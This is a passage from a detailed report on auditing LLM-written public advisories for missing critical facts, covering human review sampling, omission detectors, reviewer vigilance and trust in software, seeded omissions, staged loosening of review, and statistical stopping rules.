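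Pinterest's figures correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to assume that a lack of complaints means there are no faults.

The system's labeling step doesn't transfer well to advisories. An LLM labels most of the sampled posts, and people check a random subsample. Dobi and colleagues report that the LLM is nearly as accurate as human reviewers at this task, but the task is to find forbidden images that are present, and LLMs are much worse at detecting missing facts. False alarms are a concern even for Pinterest. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the violations it reports are false.

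### Model labels corrected by human ones

Several papers from 2026 keep people as the final judges and use a model's labels to get more out of each human review. In Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a model rates every item and people rate a sample chosen with known probabilities. The estimate is the average, over all items, of

model's prediction + (human rating − model's prediction) / chance of review

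with the second part left out for items that nobody reviewed. Suppose the model predicts no omission in an advisory that had a one-in-ten chance of review, and a reviewer finds one. That advisory counts as ten, which makes up for similar mistakes in advisories that nobody read. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, because the service sets the chances itself and so knows them exactly.

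A model that predicts human ratings well can save a lot of reading. Kim measures this with R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 model ratings, 65 human reviews are as informative as 200 would be without the model. However many items the model rates, the number of human reviews can't fall below (1 − R²) times the number needed without it. In the two-group example above, the detector's R² is only about 0.03 because most of its flags are false and it misses most omissions, so its labels could save at most 3% of the reviews.

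Kim also shows how to divide reviews between items that the model rates accurately and items that it rates poorly. In an example with 500 of each and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, reading 33 of the first group and 61 of the second, 94 in all, gives the precision of 200 ordinary reviews. Reading 150 and 45 instead takes 195 reviews to do at least as well. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, since few people would choose to read more of the items on which the model is reliable. By the same formula, reading an equal share of both groups takes about 101 reviews, so Kim's division saves about seven. In Kim's own comparisons with equal sampling, the method saves up to 12.9% when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, and little more than 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

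Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, report much larger savings, of up to 85%. They measured how closely LLMs agree with people about whether a document answers a search query. They grouped the items by the LLM's label, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and stopped when the margin of error was small enough. This task is very different from finding rare omissions, so an advisory service may save less. The more useful finding for such a service is that the LLM's label predicted its mistakes better than its confidence in that label did. Dividing advisories into flagged and unflagged is therefore a sensible start, even when a detector also returns a confidence figure.

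An output's chance of review can also change as results come in. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) begin with random reviews. Once they have at least 30 human labels, they start learning which items are hardest to predict and give those items a higher chance of review, while keeping a minimum chance for every item. On a public collection of chatbot comparisons, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

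Their confidence intervals remain valid however often someone looks at the results, so a service could stop as soon as the estimate was precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this. However, the method assumes that items arrive independently from a source that never changes. A broken feed or a new version of the writing model violates that assumption, which is when a service most needs a fresh estimate.

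### Omissions the detector doesn't recognise

AutoPap was much better at detecting some abnormalities than others. In the second part of their trial, Patten and colleagues ran the machine on smears already known to be abnormal. The top tenth of scores included about 81% of the high-grade lesions but only 27% to 34% of the smears with atypical glandular cells, a less common kind of abnormality. The 27% figure comes from just 22 smears. Even so, a laboratory that reread only the smears the machine selected would find few missed glandular abnormalities and could easily conclude that such misses were rare.

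An advisory service could miss every omission of a particular kind. Suppose one of its laboratories starts reporting nitrate under a new code that neither the writing model nor the detector recognises, and five more advisories an hour go out without a warning they need. The detector still flags 20 an hour, and reviewers still find two omissions among them. Every figure based on flagged advisories looks normal, although the number of undetected omissions has more than doubled.

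The random reviews of unflagged advisories would slowly reveal the change. At 16 reviews an hour, reviewers would find about six omissions a day in this group instead of fewer than three. After three days they would have found about 18 instead of eight, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At two reviews an hour, gathering the same evidence would take 24 days. Reviewers might notice sooner that several of the omissions involved nitrate from the same laboratory.

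A service that already knows which advisories are dangerous can have a person review all of them instead of relying on the detector to select them. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a Montreal laboratory where a pathologist reviewed every smear from high-risk clinics, even those the first reader had called negative. Routine smears got a quick look of 45 to 90 seconds and then the usual full reading. The water company could have someone read every notice from a district with a history of nitrate problems. These notices would have a 100% chance of review and a weight of 1, so the estimate could include them without special treatment.

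When a random review finds an omission that the detector missed, the service can add that case to the detector's rules or examples. The new version will then probably catch it, so the same case can't be used to measure the new version's detection rate. Measuring that rate requires new random reviews of advisories that the new version has passed.

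## How well human reviewers find omissions

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers find either all or half of the omissions in what they read. Two experiments with AI-written medical text suggest that half is more accurate, and may even be too high.

### Doctors answering patients' messages

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the errors planted in four of the replies. One reply misspelled a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. The other two had harmful omissions. One didn't tell a patient with signs of a blood clot to get urgent care, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

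For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, according to epocrates. Only one physician fixed all four. The average physician missed 66.6% of them (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Five caught the ketoacidosis error, but with so few physicians, the true detection rate for that error could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, so the study can't show whether omissions were harder to catch than the misspelling.

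Seven to nine physicians sent each flawed reply unedited. At least four others must have edited it without fixing the error, so a service can't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the text. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

The physicians had to supply the missing warnings from their own medical knowledge because the patients' messages didn't contain them, whereas Eastfield's nitrate reading is in the feed.

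Human review works well on some errors. *For the record*, a September 2026 review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers can see a misheard word on the page, unlike an omission.

### Three clinicians, with and without flags

Bedi and colleagues tested whether CARE, their calibrated omission detector, helps people find omissions in summaries. Three clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries beside the source record. They highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. In 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, they also saw CARE's flags.

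The main measure was the share of omissions, as labelled by GPT-5, that either the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged. This share rose from 50.4% without flags to 79.0% with them. Reviews took almost the same time, at 11.4 and 11.3 minutes each.

| Clinician | Found without flags | Found by the clinician with flags | Found by the clinician or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 71% | 84% |
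| Second | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 33% | 68% |
| All | 50.4% | 60.3% | 79.0% |

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged on the screen, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). CARE flagged the other 18.7%, but clinicians didn't highlight them. Some clinicians may have seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already flagged, and the software didn't record whether they accepted or rejected each flag.

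No clinician scored the corrected summaries, which are what matter to a patient. When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of them, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The study is decent evidence that flags bring more omissions to a reader's attention, but it provides no evidence that they improve the final text.

The gap between the third clinician and the other two may be partly due to different ideas about what belongs in a summary. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, but only 15% of those were omissions according to GPT-5's labels.

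The three reviewers at the 600-an-hour service would read about 16 advisories an hour at 11.4 minutes each, instead of 36. Reading every advisory would take 114 reviewers on duty instead of 50. If the three chose advisories at random and caught half of the omissions in them, they would stop about two of the day's 144 critical omissions, down from nine in the original calculation. If they read only the advisories flagged by Fox and colleagues' pipeline, and it performed at its benchmark rates, they would stop about 16 a day. But the pipeline would flag 17 advisories an hour, leaving the reviewers no time for a random audit.

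Shorter records would take less time to check. The clinicians took 8.4 seconds per source sentence, and at that pace a reviewer could check a water notice against a 20-line feed in under three minutes.

### When omissions are rare

Four of the 18 replies in Biro and colleagues' study had errors, but only 1% of the service's advisories lack a critical fact. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. In the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

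Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Even with these extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one sitting, so half the mammograms they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

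The radiologists knew that the second reading was a test, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the two readings. Evans and colleagues argue that people are likely to try harder when they believe the patients are real, which would have made the gap smaller. That is reasonable, although a test can also make people more careful.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible results. The effect looks real but is probably smaller than the published estimates.

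The shift was also larger when searchers learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. In some newer experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect disappeared without feedback. Advisory reviewers seldom learn what they missed, which might protect them, although Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed many planted cancers even though no one told them when they had missed one.

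Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting searchers correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses are slips by people used to pressing "absent". A radiologist writing a report has less opportunity to make that kind of slip. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

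Most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. But a later experiment found fewer misses when two people read each mammogram.

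All of these people were looking for something visible in an image, so the figures may not carry over to missing facts. A service can still take the simple precaution of having its software shuffle flagged and unflagged advisories together and hide which ones had flags. In the earlier example, reviewers read 20 flagged advisories and 16 unflagged ones an hour. Two of the flagged advisories lacked a critical fact, as did fewer than 1% of the unflagged ones. If reviewers read the two groups separately, they will soon stop expecting to find omissions in the unflagged group. If the groups are shuffled, about 6% of the combined pile will lack a critical fact.

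### Long shifts

The usual advice for monitoring work is to keep shifts short. It goes back to the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had British air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their detection rate fell after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about whether tired observers see less, report less or stop looking.

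People reviewing documents can usually set their own pace, unlike the observers of Mackworth's clock. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England and chose their own breaks. The share of cancers they caught did not fall over 200 consecutive women, which took most experts more than two hours. They got faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms.

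Earlier studies of real work had mixed results. Wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later radar study found no decline. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. A Norwegian study of breast screening found a small drop in cancers caught as sessions went on, but the drop may have had other causes.

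The English study is by far the strongest evidence on self-paced checking, and it gives a service little reason to impose a break every half hour. It doesn't justify long compulsory shifts, because the experts could stop whenever they liked. They also spent 36 seconds on a typical case, and nobody has shown that people can compare records with summaries for two hours without getting worse at it.

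### Trusting the software

Reviewers may also miss an omission because they expect the software to be right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

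| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions and made 30% of the last 40 wrong, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

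Both the software that writes advisories and the software that checks them for omissions could mislead reviewers. A fluent advisory may look finished, although the review found no study that directly tested whether confident prose increases overreliance. A detector's "no omissions found" message is more like the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study, because it gives the reviewer an answer. It would be safer to show reviewers only possible omissions and never a message that the advisory is complete.

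### Dismissed flags

Reviewers can also trust a detector too little. Doctors dismiss many of the drug-safety warnings that hospital software shows them, but dismissing a warning is an error only if the warning was right and mattered. A doctor may already be monitoring the patient for an interaction, or may have judged that the alternative drug is worse. A high override rate, the share of warnings dismissed, therefore doesn't by itself show carelessness, though managers sometimes treat it that way.

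If Fox and colleagues' pipeline performed as it did on its benchmark, it would flag about 420 advisories a day at the 600-an-hour service, and about 35 of those would lack a critical fact. Reviewers who made no mistakes would dismiss the other 385 flags, an override rate of 92%. An override rate of 95% looks similar, but those reviewers would accept only 21 flags and let through at least 14 of the 35 faulty advisories.

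In the CARE study, clinicians seemed to be weak at telling correct flags from incorrect ones, if GPT-5's labels are right. They highlighted 52% of the sentences that CARE flagged, although GPT-5 labeled only 18% of the flags as true omissions. By a rough estimate from the published averages, they highlighted about two thirds of the correct flags and half of the incorrect ones.

A service can check whether its reviewers dismiss the right flags by having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals against the source record, without seeing the first person's decision. If many dismissals were wrong, the reviewers need help, but if nearly all were right, they are spending too much time on the detector's false alarms.

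### Planting omissions

A service can measure its reviewers' detection rate directly by seeding advisories with deliberate omissions. Airports already do something similar with software that projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately notifies screeners who spot it. In the US, screeners whose monthly score is too low must take further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). At least two Welsh laboratories tested their one-minute review of cervical smears by including slides they knew to be positive, according to Castanon.

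For advisories, the procedure could go like this:

1. Take an advisory that two people have checked and found complete. Remove one critical fact everywhere it appears and leave the source record alone.
2. Put the altered advisory into the review queue at a random time, formatted like any other. Tell reviewers that the queue contains seeded omissions but not which advisories have them.
3. Block the altered version from release, whatever the reviewer decides.
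4. Count a find only if the reviewer names the missing fact. Someone who rejects the advisory over its wording hasn't found the omission.
5. Seed every important kind of omission, and record the results for each kind separately.
6. Leave seeded advisories out of any estimate of the service's own omission rate.

Evans and colleagues gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and records, kept them out of official reporting, and did not tell radiologists that a case was planted unless they tried to report it as abnormal. They also added normal cases, which let them measure false alarms. They suggest that hospitals could use the method as a routine audit.

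At 16 reviews an hour, seeding an omission in one advisory in 50 would produce about 50 seeded omissions a week. If reviewers found 30 of the 50, their detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The service needs that rate to calculate how many clean reviews a random audit requires. Getting a useful rate for each kind of omission would take several weeks.

Seeding can also make reviewers better at finding omissions. Becker and colleagues had students look for a rare letter T among Ls and added displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback. The students then found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a version with two possible targets and an eye tracker, the added displays raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked sooner at letters resembling the target they had seen most often in the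 added displays, but they didn't inspect more of the display overall.

When all the extra displays contained one of the two targets, students got no better at finding the other. A service whose seeded advisories omit only place names might therefore train its reviewers to look for place names, and then overestimate how well they find missing nitrate warnings. The benefit of seeding is also uncertain in practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screeners caught no more cancers when known cases were inserted than when two people screened each mammogram.

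Seeded omissions may also be easier or harder to find than real ones, as they were for Fox and colleagues' detectors. Copying real omissions that earlier reviews found can reduce this difference, but it still limits the test to omissions that somebody noticed.

### Estimating what two readers both missed

Two people reading the same advisories separately can give an estimate of how many real omissions exist, without planting any. Suppose the first finds 20 omissions, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader found 10 of the first reader's 20, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If 15 omissions are half of the total, the total is 30:

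estimated total = first reader's finds × second reader's finds / finds in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the readers found 25 different omissions, so there were an estimated another five that neither reader found. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With numbers this small, the total number of omissions could plausibly be from 25 to about 36.

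The formula assumes that the second reader is as likely to find an omission the first reader missed as one the first reader found. That is rarely true, because some omissions are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose there are 60 omissions, and each reader has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 subtle ones. On average, each reader finds 22 omissions (18 obvious and 4 subtle), and 16.6 of these are the same for both readers. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 16.6, or about 29, which is less than half the true number.

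The problem is worse when neither reader can detect a whole type of omission. For example, if neither recognises a laboratory's new code for nitrate, the omissions involving that code appear on neither list, and the estimate stays at 30 however many there are.

The overlap between readers' misses varies. In Evans and colleagues' study, each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the later session, and seven were found by all six. A second reader would therefore often have helped. But the study planted only cancers that someone had already been able to see, so it leaves out any that nobody could see.

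The estimate can also be too high. If one reader focuses on places and the other on hazards, their finds will overlap little even if together they miss few omissions. The overlap will also be small if they describe the same omission in different words and nobody matches the entries, or if they list false alarms. Someone should check every find against the source record before calculating the estimate.

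Two people with different training, or working from different records, are less likely to miss the same omissions. A detector that uses the same model as the system that wrote the advisory is a poor second reader. In most services, the two-reader estimate of omissions is best treated as a minimum.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

A service can show its reviewers the advisory alone, the advisory beside its source record, or a specific fact to confirm. No trial covers all three, but the two medical experiments give some idea of what to expect.

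| Reviewer's task | Omissions found | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the advisory alone | Not measured | – |
| Edit a reply beside the patient's message | About a third of errors of all kinds | – |
| Compare a summary with its source | 50.4% | 11.4 minutes |
| Compare them with flags showing | 60.3%, or 79.0% counting every flag | 11.3 minutes |
| Check only the flagged sentences | At most 56.7% | Perhaps 3.5 minutes |

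The first option is suitable only for faults visible in the text, such as an empty field or a notice with no place name.

The last row is an estimate. CARE's flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, so reviewers who checked only the flags could find at most that share. Each review had about 25 flags, which would take 3.5 minutes to check at 8.4 seconds each, although checking a flag might take longer than reading a sentence. Even if it took twice as long, reviewers could check more advisories in an hour this way than by reading each record in full, and might find more omissions in total.

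They would also miss the 22.3% of omissions that the clinicians found but CARE hadn't flagged, and they would depend on the detector in the way that worries overreliance researchers. A service can guard against careless agreement by requiring the reviewer to point to the missing fact in the source record and show where it belongs in the advisory.

For a short notice like Eastfield's, the reviewer could read the feed and the notice and write down anything missing before seeing the detector's list. This adds little time and keeps the reviewer's search independent of the detector, which a two-reader estimate requires. For a hospital record of 580 sentences, it makes more sense to start with the named facts and fully read only a random sample. The service could find out which arrangement works better for its own reviewers by seeding omissions under each.

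## Deciding when to release, hold or stop

A flag means only that an advisory may lack a fact. Holding the advisory protects readers if the fact is missing, but it delays a warning they may need. For each type of advisory, the service has to decide in advance whether an incomplete warning or a late one is the greater risk.

### Omission against delay

Holding an advisory for review does less harm than releasing it if

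p × s × H > D

where p is the chance that the advisory lacks a critical fact, s is the chance that a reviewer finds and fixes the omission, H is the expected harm if the advisory goes out without the fact, and D is the harm from waiting. H and D must be in the same unit, which here is expected serious injuries.

At the service handling 600 advisories an hour, the pipeline that Fox and colleagues recommend would flag about 17 an hour, of which 1.5 would lack a critical fact. The probability p that an advisory lacks a critical fact is about 8.4% if it is flagged and 0.8% if it is not. Suppose reviewers find half of the omissions in what they read. The other figures below are invented.

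| | Flood evacuation alert | Chart summary for tomorrow's clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if a critical fact is missing | 1 | 0.05 |
| Harm per minute of delay | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| Delay for review | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Harm prevented by holding, if flagged | 0.042 | 0.0021 |
| Harm from the delay | 0.1 | 0.00012 |
| Better choice if flagged | Release | Hold |

The flood alert should go out even though the detector flagged it. A hold would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about two minutes. A reviewer who checked just the named fact might finish in that time, but only if they were free when the alert arrived. If the detector did no better than it did on real clinical notes, where false alarms were much more common, the limit would drop to about 35 seconds.

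The summary is an easier case because holding it would still be right if H were ten times smaller. By this calculation, holding even an unflagged summary is slightly better than releasing it, but the service writes about 580 unflagged advisories an hour and its reviewers have time for only 19. They should start with the advisories where a few minutes of reading prevents the most harm.

The people who write the completeness specification can estimate these numbers for each type of advisory, since nobody can estimate them for each advisory as it comes in. They can also check whether the decision would change if an estimate were badly wrong. For the flood alert, it would change if the harm from delay were less than half the estimate.

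### Other choices

An urgent advisory can go out immediately and go to the front of the review queue. If the reviewer finds an omission, the service sends an update a few minutes later. This is usually better than releasing the advisory without any review, although some people will already have acted on the first version.

Another choice is to send a short core of verified facts and complete it later. For Eastfield, the core might be: "Eastfield Water: do not drink tap water in Eastfield. Use bottled water, including for baby formula. More details by 3 pm." The instruction has to be safe whatever the unchecked facts turn out to be. Bottled water, unlike boiled tap water, is safe whether or not nitrate is high. But it is more trouble for residents than boiling, and shops may run out, so someone must be responsible for sending the full notice by 3 pm, although some people will see only the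 first message.

The last option is a fixed template with no LLM involved. US wireless carriers will have to support template phone alerts in English and 14 other languages from 2028, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. A template always includes its fixed sentences, but it can't include an unusual fact, such as a blocked road, unless someone has added a slot for it.

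Most US emergency managers don't face this choice yet. EM1, the company whose model rewrote the New Mexico flood alert, has contracts with about 100 agencies and school districts. Grist reports that none of them automates extreme weather alerts.

### Earthquake warnings

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake early warning system, is meant to warn people in the seconds before shaking arrives. A five-minute review would make the warning useless, so all checks before release have to be automatic.

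On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025).

In its preliminary analysis, USGS (2026) traced the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against false signals, but they weren't enough. USGS is changing how the software handles false triggers without slowing it down.

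Three of the five station signals behind the Nevada warning had the same cause, so the five were weaker confirmation than they seemed. An advisory service could make the same mistake by treating two feeds that come through one supplier as independent. Because the warning was a false alarm and not an omission, it is little help in estimating how often automatic checks miss facts. But it shows why a service with no time for review needs a fast way to correct its mistakes.

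### Translated weather warnings

The US National Weather Service (NWS) has more time, and it handles urgent and routine texts differently. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes its AI translation programme, which began with a pilot in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Forecasters there translated each hurricane text with the software, then had one hour to review and edit the translation before the system published it automatically.

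A hold with a time limit keeps a busy office from blocking a translation indefinitely, but forecasters are busiest during a hurricane, when releasing an unread translation could do the most harm. A service that uses a time limit should record whether anyone opened each advisory before time ran out. Otherwise it may count unread advisories as reviewed.

Urgent warnings can skip the forecasters and go straight to the translation model. When an English sentence exactly matches an earlier one, the model reuses the translation that people have checked. It translates the rest itself. A second model, without the weather training, translates the result back into English, and software compares it with the original. If the Spanish version left out a road closure, the new English version should lack it too. This is easier than checking a summary because everything in the original belongs in the translation.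 The comparison can't detect a fact that was missing from the original English warning.

A correct translation can also get a low comparison score. The software's Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the preferred human translation, but its back-translation scored 6.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and on which scores below 15 count as bad. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues explain that BLEU works poorly on short phrases. A service that held every text scoring below 15 would have held this correct translation. According to the team's 2026 poster, *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, the scores go to a dashboard that shows which products and languages need retraining, so they mainly benefit later translations.

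Each translation carries a disclaimer that it may omit information and that the English text is authoritative, which is little help to someone who can't read English. Readers can also give a translation a thumbs-down to send it to a human reviewer, but Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge that readers may not notice an omission in fluent text.

GAO found that the NWS had not documented measurable performance goals for the project. Without a goal for accuracy, it is hard to say how many errors should stop automatic release. A fallback has to cover the loss of a supplier as well as a faulty model. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the translation contract expired in March 2025 and that service lapsed briefly until the agency signed a new one. According to Smart Cities Dive, the new contract is worth about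 $600,000 a year instead of $1 million, which leaves the NWS with "limited ability" to improve the programme.

### Loosening review in stages

A new system can start with people reading everything and move to lighter checks as evidence builds up. Utah is doing this with Nolla Health, whose app has prescribed acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit since October 5, 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the stages:

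1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the first stage as stricter. Two physicians must approve every prescription. Before the company can apply to move on, the physicians must agree with the software at least 95% of the time, and the software must never have missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy that should have blocked the prescription. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses automatic prescribing and brings back full review.

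These numbers support only modest claims. If reviewers find no errors in 100 independent cases, the zero-failure formula puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about 3%, with 95% confidence. For 500 cases, the limit is about 0.6%. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, those limits double. The agreement benchmark is even looser, since five disagreements in 100 are consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as about 10%.

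If 1% of a service's advisories lacked a critical fact, perfect reviewers would still find nothing wrong in the first 100 about 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time in the first 500. A first stage of 100 can therefore catch a very bad system, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

Utah has already raised the number of cases required in another pilot. Doctronic's software, which renews existing prescriptions, could originally move to the next stage after 250 renewals in total. It now needs 250 for each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, the error rate in each group could still have been as high as 11% even if all 25 of its renewals were error-free. With 250 error-free renewals in each group, that upper limit falls to 1.2%.

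Doctronic's early results show why full review was needed. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended over five months, a worse rate than Utah requires of Nolla. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months. But clinicians were still authorising every request, so this is little evidence of what the software would do alone.

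The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This fairly describes Nolla's third stage, in which a faulty prescription could wait a month for review and might have a 90% chance of never being reviewed. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be a poor plan for flood warnings.

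The number of advisories is also a poor measure of experience when a service writes them quickly. Nolla may take months to reach 500 patients, but the 600-an-hour service writes 500 advisories in 50 minutes, perhaps all on one quiet afternoon. Besides a minimum count, the service should require a minimum period long enough to include nights, storms and a failed feed.

### A rule for stopping

After the last stage, the service needs a rule that it can apply after every review. One option is a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

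new score = max(0, old score + w)

w = ln(p₁ / p₀) if the reviewer finds an omission

w = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if the advisory is complete

Here p₀ is the normal omission rate and p₁ is a rate high enough to justify stopping. Each omission raises the score, and each complete advisory lowers it slightly. Because the score can't go below zero, a long good record doesn't delay the alarm, as it would if the alarm used the average omission rate since launch.

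The reviewers read about 19 randomly chosen unflagged advisories an hour, and about 0.8% of these normally lack a critical fact. If the service wants to stop when that share rises to 4%, an omission adds 1.61 to the score and a complete advisory subtracts 0.033. Dividing both by 0.033 simplifies the scoring, so an omission adds 49 points and a complete advisory subtracts one. The service sets the alarm at 147 points.

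| Random review | Score before | Result | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 0 | Omission | 49 |
| 45th | 25 | Omission | 74 |
| 60th | 60 | Omission | 109 |
| 70th | 100 | Omission | 149, alarm |

If the reviewers never miss an omission, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 10,800 reviews, or every 24 days. It detects a jump to 4% after an average of 136 reviews, or about seven hours, and by then about 165 incomplete advisories have gone out. Setting the alarm at 98 points cuts the delay to just under five hours but causes a false alarm every four or five days. If reviewers catch only half the omissions, p₀ and p₁ should both be halved, and detection takes about twice as long.

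A chart that takes seven hours to raise an alarm is too slow to be the only protection. The service can run a second chart on flags from the detector, which checks all 600 advisories an hour. If the flag rate doubled from 3% to 6%, that chart could raise an alarm in about an hour. It would also raise a false alarm about once every three weeks. The service still needs the random reviews to find omissions that the detector can't recognise. It should also stop a type of advisory as soon as reviewers find the same field missing twice in a day.

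The service should still send some advisories during a stop. When an alarm goes off, it can switch the affected type of advisory to its template, hold the routine ones, and leave the other types running while someone looks for the cause.

### What should restart full review

Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors may change a tool significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A service can guard against this by deciding beforehand which changes would invalidate the earlier evidence.

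| Change | What needs full review again |
|---|---|
| New writing model, or a new version of it | Every type of advisory |
| New prompt | Every type that uses the prompt |
| New template | That type |
| New input feed, or a new format in an old one | Every advisory that depends on the feed |
| New detector | Nothing, but the service must measure its detection and false-alarm rates again |

Full review of 600 advisories an hour would take 50 people, so the new version should write only a small share at first. It could write 18 an hour, all read by reviewers before release, while the old version writes the rest. After about 17 hours the reviewers would have read 300. They would expect to find three omissions at the usual 1% omission rate and 12 at a 4% rate. If the service went back to the old version whenever they found eight or more, it would reject a new version as good as the old one about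 1% of the time and accept one with a 4% omission rate about 9% of the time.

This uses up the time for random reviews, so the old version goes unaudited for most of a day. It also doesn't work for a feed that has already changed, because no old version remains. Advisories that depend on that feed should go out by template or wait for a person.

### Correcting advisories already sent

When a reviewer finds a critical omission in a released advisory, others probably have the same fault. To find them, the service must have kept the following for every advisory:

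- the source record as it stood when the system wrote the text
- the versions of the model, prompt, template and detector
- the flags, and who reviewed the advisory
- where the advisory went, and when

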